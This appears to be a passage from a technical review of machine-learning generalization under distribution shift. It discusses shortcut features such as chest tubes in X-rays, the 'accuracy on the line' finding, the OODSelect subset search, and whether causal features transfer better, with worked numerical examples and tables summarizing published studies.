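All of these checks start from a rise in error, so they miss a shortcut that works equally well in both environments. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the network learned to use the tube as a cue.

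Suppose that 10% of the X-rays at each of two hospitals show a collapsed lung. A tube is visible in 80% of those X-rays and in 1% of the others. A predictor that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a tube is wrong for $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2.9\%$ of X-rays at either hospital. Its transfer gap is zero, and its error is well below the 10% of a predictor that never reports a collapsed lung. A predictor trained at the second hospital would probably learn the same cue, so the transfer excess would be close to zero too. But the patients who most need a diagnosis are the untreated ones, and the predictor misses all of them except any who have a tube for another reason.

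The low error is good evidence that the predictor copes with any differences in scanners and patients between the two hospitals. But it doesn't show whether the predictor relies on the tube, because both hospitals X-ray most of these patients after treatment.

### Shared shortcuts in question answering

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests how well published datasets detect known shortcuts. The models studied receive a passage and a question, and mark the words in the passage that answer the question. Such models often pick words that are close to where the question's own words appear in the passage. For a "who" question, they may pick the first person named.

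Štefánik and colleagues compared ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. For each of five known shortcuts, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. If a model answers 90% of the first group correctly and 81% of the second, its reliance is 10%.

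Štefánik and colleagues then tested the same models on five other datasets. If accuracy on an outside dataset detects shortcuts, the models that score highest there should rely on shortcuts least. They compared the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by shortcut reliance using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on the shortcuts.

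| Dataset | Correlation with the shortcut ranking when used for testing | Shortcut reliance of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

SearchQA and Natural Questions did far worse than SQuAD's own validation questions, which involve no change of environment. Three outside datasets did slightly better than SQuAD. But with only ten models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.25, so the differences among the top four datasets mean little. SQuAD also has an advantage because the measure of reliance comes from the same questions as the SQuAD score.

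A poorly chosen outside dataset can favor a model that relies more on shortcuts. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, and its average reliance on the shortcuts was 4.65%. The two models that tied for the highest accuracy on SQuAD relied on them less, at 3.61% and 4.07%. Some shortcuts went undetected on every dataset. For example, no dataset's ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.29 with reliance on one of the five shortcuts, a preference for answers of a certain length.

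The training results show that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's known shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. Even models trained on AdversarialQA relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts examined in this part of the study, and models trained on NewsQA on four. A SQuAD model may therefore score well on the other datasets by using these shortcuts.

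But shared shortcuts don't explain which datasets made good tests. TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking, although training on it produced one of the models that relied most on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters more. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and Natural Questions' passages contain references, so accuracy on these two datasets may mostly reflect how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

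### Accuracy on the line

Evidence from many models at once seemed for a time to show that shortcuts rarely do harm. Accuracy on the line is a strong positive correlation, across many models, between accuracy in the training environment and accuracy outside it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured both accuracies for each. They converted the accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. After this conversion, the models often lay close to a straight line:

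$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}) + b$$

On a remade CIFAR-10 test set, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. On satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. On camera trap photographs from new sites, it accounted for 88.1% among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% among networks trained from scratch. In tests on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

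The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so models usually lose accuracy outside the training environment. With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, a model with 90% accuracy in the training environment has about 78.3% outside it, and one with 95% has about 87.4%. The transfer gap shrinks from 11.7 points to 7.6. A smaller gap in a more accurate model may therefore just reflect its position on the line, and doesn't show that the model has stopped using a shortcut.

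According to Stanford HAI, benchmark developers have cited accuracy on the line as a reason to dismiss the problem of spurious correlations. The argument has some force because better training should help a model use every predictive feature, including shortcuts. If shortcuts often failed outside the training environment, the most accurate models should do worse there, but in the accuracy-on-the-line experiments they did better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no method clearly beat ERM seemed to fit this view.

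The three-variable example shows the weakness in this argument. Take three predictors that give the laboratory reading a weight of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, with the best weight on $X_1$ for each at the training hospital. With $s=1$, their mean squared errors are:

| Weight on the reading | $c=1$ (training) | $c=0.8$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.88 |
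| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 3.50 |

If the reading becomes a fifth weaker, the predictor that relies on it most still has the lowest error. Predictors that do better in training also do better at the new hospital. This matches the pattern of accuracy on the line, but the improvement comes entirely from a spurious feature. If the reading reverses, the order of the predictors reverses too. At $c=0.5$, relying more on the reading lowers the error up to a point and then raises it.

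If models that are more accurate in the training environment also tend to be more accurate in the new one, their extra accuracy may come from causal features or from shortcuts that still work there.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to the pattern. On the tissue slides from different hospitals, models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from 50% (the same as guessing) to 95% at a new one. The pattern also failed to hold for some artificial distortions of the CIFAR-10 images, such as random noise.

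Teney, Oh and colleagues later found cases in which higher accuracy in the training environment went with lower accuracy in a new one (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks trained on the tissue slides with different random seeds, froze each network's features, and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

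The range of accuracies at the training hospitals was narrow, so this pattern was sometimes hard to see. Teney and colleagues widened the range by training 24 final predictors together and penalising them for responding to the same features. Across these predictors, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as accuracy at the training hospitals increased, much as the error at $c=0.5$ first falls and then rises. Without this training method, they also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

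Earlier studies may have missed such inverse patterns because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, combining all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared. These models had nearly the same accuracy in the training environment but very different accuracies outside it. Choosing settings by validation in the training environment has a similar effect, because it discards the less accurate models before anyone tests how well they transfer.

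Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often inverse patterns occur. Their clearest examples come from final predictors trained to be unusual, so the study is better evidence that these patterns exist than that they are common in ordinary training.

Noisy labels are one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave some coloured digits random wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker relation between colour and label. Networks that were more accurate in training were also more accurate on the test images when there was little label noise, but less accurate when there was a lot.

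They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite photographs, after making the type of land use depend on the region in the training data. The results depended on the noise and on how closely the networks fitted it:

| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Correlation between accuracy in training and outside |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Perfect | Positive |
| Each label noisy with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
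| Each label noisy with probability 0.5 | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a network must use some irrelevant detail that distinguishes that image from others. On new images from the same environment, the network's responses to many such details tend to cancel out, so each has little effect. When the environment changes many of the details in the same direction, the effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with a linear model. As the dataset grew, accuracy rose in the training environment, but with noisy labels it fell outside that environment because there were more wrong labels to fit.

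The result without added noise matters most for the claim that shortcuts are rare, because accuracy on the line appeared even though Sanyal and colleagues had built a spurious relation into the training data.

### Shifts that expose a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the correlation between the non-causal features and the outcome must reverse outside the training environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

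A weaker correlation in the test environment is not enough to expose the shortcut. In the three-variable example with $s=1$, a test at a hospital where the laboratory reading has half its original strength would still favour the shortcut.

Accuracy on the line fails when models differ mainly in how much they use a shortcut that the new environment reverses. The models that use it most have the highest accuracy in training and the lowest in the new environment, so the two accuracies are negatively correlated. If the models also differ in how well they use causal features, the correlation may be weak instead, but it can't be strongly positive while shortcut use explains much of the difference in accuracy. A strong positive correlation across a varied group of models is therefore a sign that using the shortcut doesn't lower accuracy in the new environment.

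Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains no harmful shift in them. A model can then use every correlation in the training data and still do well. They audited leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They also list the few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change how a feature relates to an outcome.

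Accuracy on the line disappears if a shift exposes shortcuts, but it can also disappear for other reasons. The new images may be so unfamiliar that every model does badly, or random seeds may scatter the results. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, the sign of the correlation depended on label noise as well as on the spurious relation. Stanford HAI reports the advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This helps rule out uninformative benchmarks, but someone still has to check that a particular shortcut has changed in those that remain.

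The label "misspecified" also applies to only one use of a benchmark. A developer can use a test in which every shortcut still works to measure the error at hospitals like the tested ones. The audit's findings are a problem for anyone who uses the same test to conclude that a model has no shortcuts.

### OODSelect

A strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in training and their accuracy on a whole outside test set can hide a negative one over a large part of that set. Suppose one model has 80% accuracy in training and another has 90%. On three quarters of the outside images, the first gets 72% right and the second 70%. On the remaining quarter, the first gets 60% right and the second 84%. The second model has higher overall accuracy on the outside images, 73.5% compared with 69%, even though it is less accurate on three quarters of them.

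Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models in the training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those environments.
2. Record whether each model classifies each outside image correctly.
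3. Choose a subset size $S$ and search for the $S$ outside images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in training.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the subset includes image $j$. The search in the third step is then

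$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}),\ \Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1}{S}Zs\right)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}$ lists the models' accuracies in training. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

The chest X-ray subset was the largest as a share of its test set. The paper trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them. A detailed table in the paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for one of 50,000, so the correlation is negative whichever figure for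 the 55,000 is right.

Results varied greatly between datasets. For each dataset, the table below shows the largest subset reported in Salaudeen and colleagues' detailed results with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also shows the subset's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, and the correlation for an equal number of the most often misclassified images.

| Outside test set | Correlation, whole set | Selected images | Correlation, selected | Correlation, most misclassified | Rank correlation, selected |
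|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
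| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Only about 6% of the PACS sketches could form such a subset, and even there the rank correlation is positive, as it is for hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the chest X-rays and the comments but not for the PACS sketches or hospital 5. In one published abstract, the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of image. In the conference listing, Salaudeen and colleagues make the weaker claim that it "can be" one, which fits the table better.

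### Subsets chosen for a negative correlation

Choosing images because they produce a negative correlation seems circular, since a search through enough images could find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues' strongest protection against this is using separate models. They chose the images with 60% of the models, picked the search settings with another 20%, and reported the correlation for the last 20%. A subset of images that only fitted chance patterns in the first group would not keep its negative correlation in the last. Similar networks may share chance patterns, so Salaudeen and colleagues also tried keeping each family of networks on one side of the split. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions were the same.

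A random subset of 55,000 chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the whole set, so subset size is not the explanation.

Comparing OODSelect's selections with the most misclassified examples tests whether it simply finds difficult cases. It clearly does not for the chest X-rays and the comments, where the same number of difficult examples gave a strong positive correlation. The evidence is much weaker for VLCS, where the correlation was −0.33 for the selected images and −0.23 for the most difficult ones, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. The comparison is not very informative when the subset is very small, because every model gets the hardest examples wrong and there is no variation left to correlate.

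These controls make it likely that the negative correlations in the chest X-rays and comments are real, but they don't show that shortcuts caused them. A difference in labelling could produce the same pattern. Suppose the fifth X-ray collection counts some minor changes as abnormal and the other four don't. On images with only those changes, a model that follows the training rule 80% of the time scores 20%, and a better model that follows it 90% of the time scores 10%, although neither uses a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that their X-ray collections have different annotation guidelines, so this explanation needs checking. Running the same search on held-out images from the training environments would also help, because a change of environment could not explain a large negative subset there.

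The contents of the subsets offer some clues. Among camera-trap images, OODSelect tended to pick partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and to leave out centered bobcats in daylight. The selected chest X-rays were more likely to be labeled with certain pleural conditions (68% against 61% for the whole set). They also differed from the whole set in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. These differences are statistically significant, but a difference of seven points is too small to identify a shortcut. Using language models to describe the subsets automatically gave inconsistent results.

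The subsets also depend on which models one tests. General vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks had positive correlations on the selected images, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets before, and because the supposed training environments were not the ones these models were trained in. Someone with a new kind of model should therefore repeat the search rather than assume the published subsets will be the difficult ones.

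### Checks before trusting a low transfer error

Most of these checks cost less than collecting a new environment, and the first needs no model at all.

1. Measure how each suspected shortcut relates to the outcome in both environments. In the collapsed-lung example, count how often a tube appears with and without the condition. If the figures are 80% and 1% at both hospitals, the transfer test can't detect reliance on the tube, however low the error is.
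2. Train a predictor on the shortcut alone and put it through the same test. If it passes, a low error from the real predictor is no evidence that it uses anything better. This also works when the shortcut is hard to summarise as a number: one can train on the background with the animal cut out, for example, or on the border of an X-ray.
3. Score the cases that the shortcut gets wrong separately, as Štefánik and colleagues did with questions. The tube predictor has an error of 2.9% overall but 100% on collapsed lungs without a tube. Only about 20 of every 1,000 X-rays are of that kind, so it is usually necessary to collect more of them.
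4. Compare several models, including early versions and versions with different random seeds, and don't discard those with lower accuracy in training. If accuracy in training and accuracy outside rise together, the new environment probably doesn't penalise the shortcuts on which the models differ. Plot the versions from each training run separately as well, because Teney and colleagues' inverse patterns disappeared when they combined the runs.
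5. Check a sample of the training labels. If many are wrong and the network fits nearly all of them, retrain it with earlier stopping and compare the two versions outside. Sanyal and colleagues' results suggest that the version with lower accuracy in training may transfer better.
6. Break the error down by recorded groups, such as untreated patients or night-time photographs. With enough models, OODSelect can suggest other groups, but someone should relabel a sample of the selected cases before blaming a shortcut.
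7. Look for an environment where the suspected relation is absent or reversed. For the chest tube, this could be an emergency department that X-rays patients before treating them. If nobody can find one, report the low error together with the shortcuts that were equally strong in both environments, so that readers know which ones the test could not have detected.

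## Do causal features transfer better in practice?

In theory, a predictor that uses only causes of the outcome has an advantage because changes in spurious relations can't raise its error if the mechanism stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps with ordinary changes of environment. In 16 prediction tasks, they compared predictors trained only on causes with predictors trained on every available feature. They found no task in which the causes alone gave better accuracy in the new environment.

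### Sorting the features

All 16 tasks use tables of recorded facts, such as a survey respondent's age, education and habits, to predict one of two outcomes. Fourteen of them come from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with natural changes of environment that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

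- A **causal** feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- The **arguably causal** set contains all the causal features, along with those that plausibly affect the outcome but are less certain to, or that the outcome may also affect.
- An **anti-causal** feature is an effect. The outcome almost certainly influences it, and the reverse is hard to argue.

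Some features, such as the year of the survey, often fit none of these groups and appear only in the full set.

The diabetes task shows how strict the sorting of features is. It uses about 1.4 million responses to an American health survey, with white respondents as the training environment and all other racial groups as the test environment. Only four of the 25 features count as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Diet, exercise and current smoking are also only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a reason to buy because treatment is expensive.

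The table gives the number of features for six of the tasks:

| Task | Training environment | Test environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | US outside New England | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
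| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Voting | US outside the South | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | 0 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 where there were enough training environments to use methods that compare environments. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks and Invariant Risk Minimization. For each kind, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environment. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

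### Accuracy with and without the non-causal features

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features matched or beat the causal features on accuracy in both environments | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features matched or beat the causal features in both environments | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome | 7 of 16 |
| The transfer gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
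| The transfer gap was indistinguishable between all features and arguably causal features | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones raised accuracy in the test environment | 5 of 5 |
| Causal training methods beat standard methods trained on the arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

"Matched or beat" allows for sampling error, so the first row doesn't mean that the full set had a clear lead in every task.

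The accuracy results are more informative than the gap results. If a model always predicts the more common outcome, its gap depends only on how common that outcome is in each environment. In the diabetes task, such a model's accuracy differs by 4.7 percentage points between the two environments. Models using the causal features had a smaller gap than those using the full set in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they achieved this by predicting the more common outcome. Transfer excess would be a better comparison, but Nastl and Hardt trained no models in the test environments.

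Adding the anti-causal features to the causes helped every time, even though on their own they did no better than a constant prediction in the training environment and did extremely badly in the test environment in two of the five tasks. This may be because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Suppose 15% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds, which raises the probability to 35%. The best guess is still "no diabetes", so blood pressure alone doesn't improve accuracy. If a combination of causes also triples the odds, independently of blood pressure, the two together raise the probability to 61% and change the guess.

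Algorithms that search for causes in data did not help the causal approach. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. The PC algorithm, which infers causes by testing which variables are independent of each other, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. The only cause it returned for diabetes was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt classify as an effect.

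The full feature sets transferred at least as well as the causal features alone, even though they included known effects of the outcome and features with no clear causal role. Anyone who took the lowest transfer error as a sign of causal features would therefore have been wrong repeatedly. Using only causal features didn't guarantee a low transfer error either, and often gave a model little better than a constant.

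### Misclassified features

Nastl and Hardt probably put some features in the wrong group, and they checked how much this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time and, separately, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. With one exception, no reduced causal set had higher accuracy in the test environment than the full causal set. The enlarged arguably causal sets did as well as the original set or better.

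A second check avoids the sorting. For 14 tasks, Nastl and Hardt trained models on 500 random subsets of the features. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. All the winning subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student succeeds. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. The exception in the first check came from the same task and the same missing feature.

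These checks make it unlikely that a single misplaced feature explains the results, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that several are misplaced at once. The income task has about 8 million possible feature subsets, so a random sample of 500 could easily miss a rare good one.

### Missing causes and mild shifts

Rearranging the recorded features can't make up for a cause that nobody recorded. For example, the four causal features for diabetes don't include age, although Nastl and Hardt count age as a cause of high blood pressure. An effect of the outcome can partly replace a missing cause because it carries information about unmeasured causes.

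Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows how much this can matter. An outcome has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$, such as symptoms of a disease:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_4 = Y + \text{noise}$$

Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, the averages of both causes rise by $t$, and $X_3$ rises by $t$ more than the change in $Y$ would produce. The relation between $X_4$ and $Y$ stays the same. Their equations imply these mean squared errors for predictors trained in the old environment:

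| Features | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The predictor that uses only $X_1$ has the highest error and the largest rise in error, because it omits a cause that shifts between environments. A feature set limited to definite causes risks the same omission.

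Measuring a cause badly has a similar effect. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) points out that a predictor gives weight to non-causal features when its causal features contain measurement error. The error also makes the recorded cause a less stable predictor across populations. Suppose $Y$ equals a cause plus noise, and a survey records the cause with an error of variance 1. The best coefficient on the recorded value is 1/2 in a population where the cause has variance 1, and 4/5 where it has variance 4.

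The table also shows why mild shifts favour the full set. The predictor with all four features beats the one with only the two causes until $t$ reaches about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise in the symptom. In the three-variable example, too, the causal predictor won only after a large change in the laboratory reading.

Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations. They generated data from a known causal graph, trained on 1,000 cases, and shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by 0 to 10 units, with noise of standard deviation 1. The full set of features gave the best accuracy in the new environment unless the shift affected only the anti-causal features. Even then, the causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

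It is harder to say whether the shifts in the real tasks were mild. Nastl and Hardt measured how much the relation between features and outcome changed, and their values range from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. The full set of features did at least as well at both extremes, so the result isn't limited to tasks where little changed. But the values are hard to compare between datasets, and a large one doesn't mean any relation weakened enough to make a shortcut harmful.

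### Changes in the outcome mechanism

Causal features lose their advantage if the mechanism that produces the outcome also changes. Nastl and Hardt argue that social scientists expect such changes. They give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

In some of the tasks, the relation between the recorded causes and the target probably changes between environments. In the unemployment task, the test environment consists of people without a high school diploma, and education isn't among the 26 features. If education affects employment, people with the same recorded causes will have different chances of being unemployed in the two environments. The causal predictor then fails for the same reason as the predictor with only $X_1$.

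*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to the study, makes this its main criticism. It observes that the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome changed between environments, while some non-causal features were stable, so it is unsurprising that the full set did better. The reply argues that Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether each feature was stable before including it, and that their results show that the theory's assumptions failed and do not test causal predictors.

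Nastl and Hardt largely agree about the assumptions. They say their findings don't contradict the theory, but suggest that real tables of this kind seldom meet its conditions. The proposed check would also test a different strategy, because choosing features for their stability would keep some effects and drop some causes. It would have to rely on the training environments, since using the test environment to check stability would leak information from it.

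### When ordinary training is enough

In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) explain that ERM already finds features that transfer if the stable features contain all the information about the outcome that the spurious ones do. In their example, illness severity affects both how long a patient stays in hospital and whether the patient returns. Length of stay is the spurious feature, because hospitals differ in how long they keep patients. It predicts readmission but adds nothing once severity is known, so the best predictor in the training data ignores it. If the hospital records severity only roughly, length of stay becomes useful again, and ERM will use it.

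This condition can't explain most of Nastl and Hardt's results. If the causal features had contained all the relevant information, removing the others would not have made the predictions worse.

Salaudeen and Koyejo also describe a case in which the features that transfer are effects of the outcome being predicted. Doctors predict a disease from the symptoms it causes, and that relation can be the same everywhere. ERM isn't guaranteed to find the stable symptoms if others change from place to place, but it does well when the changes are small, as in the example with four features.

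Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. If two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best guess for each person is the same in both, whether or not the features used are causes. A model close to the best possible one in the first environment will also be close to the best in the second. This can hold even if the probabilities change somewhat. If one group's chance of the outcome falls from 80% to 60%, the best guess for its members is still that the outcome will happen. Nastl and Hardt think that standard methods often come close to the best possible accuracy on tabular data, so they recommend using all the features.

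### Worst-case guarantees and the burden of proof

Defenders of causal prediction can reply that its guarantee was never about typical shifts. Let $f_{\text{causal}}$ be the predictor that follows the true causal mechanism, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of distributions that arbitrary interventions on the features can produce. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[\ell(Y, f_{\text{causal}}(X))\right] \;\le\; \min_f \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right]$$

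The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case loss that any predictor can achieve. The inequality gives an upper bound on the causal predictor's loss, but another predictor may do much better in any particular environment. The inequality assumes a fixed mechanism and no missing causes.

Nastl and Hardt accept the mathematics but question whether it applies. They say the burden of proof is on proponents of causal methods, who should provide real datasets where those methods succeed. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who recommends dropping useful features from a working predictor. But 16 tasks in which no shortcut failed badly can't show that none ever will. Salaudeen and colleagues' conditions also imply that a benchmark can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the outcome reverses or becomes weak enough.

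Using only the causes doesn't always give the lowest worst-case error, either. In the example with four features, adding $X_4$ halves the error at every value of $t$. Anyone who knows that $X_4$ has a stable relation to the outcome should therefore keep it.

### Evidence in favour of causal features

Nastl and Hardt themselves describe two medical cases where causal knowledge might have helped. In one, researchers in the 1990s used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Doctors who followed a predictor that had learned this pattern would have sent home people who needed the most treatment. This case is a strong reason to ask why a feature predicts the outcome, although it doesn't show that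 a predictor limited to causes would have been more accurate.

In the second case, models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Models that used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, lost much less accuracy. Nastl and Hardt say this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. The models may also have done better because the grouped features kept the same meaning when the record system changed.

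*CAFE* (2026) describes a method that constructs new features using an approximate causal graph. The tests used Folktables, the collection of American census tasks from which four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks derive. When the location changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or the year from 2014 to 2018, the method kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than the unprocessed features. This suggests causal information can help in building features, but the method uses the graph only as a loose guide, so the result doesn't show that removing non-causal features helps.

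The economic models in Andrews and colleagues' study also transferred better than flexible methods. But both kinds of model used the same inputs, so the economic models' advantage came from the form they assumed for the relation between inputs and outcome, rather than from the choice of features. None of these studies gives the example Nastl and Hardt asked for, a natural change of environment in which the same method does better with causes alone than with all the features.

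### Choosing between feature sets with a few new cases

Even a small number of labelled cases from the new environment can help decide which features to use. Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure for linear predictors with squared error:

1. Train one predictor in the old environment for each candidate set of features, including the full set.
2. Fit another predictor to half of the new cases. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If none remain, use the new predictor.
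3. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat until the set stops changing or no candidate is left.

The second step protects against using an old predictor that is much worse than one trained on the new cases alone. The number of cases needed to tell two good candidates apart is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell them apart with far fewer cases.

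Choosing between feature sets is therefore easiest when the shift is large. In the example with four features, the full set and the set without $X_3$ differ in error by 0.83 at $t=3$ but only by 0.06 at $t=1$. Telling them apart takes about 15 times as many cases at $t=1$ as at $t=3$, but choosing the wrong set at $t=1$ also adds very little error.

The procedure can be used without knowing which features are causes. When Kostin and colleagues applied it to measurements of ten genes, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features, so they used all 512 subsets as candidates. Causal knowledge can shorten the list, so that fewer new cases are needed, but the choice still depends on errors in the environment where the predictor will be used.

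## Shifts unlike those between the tested environments

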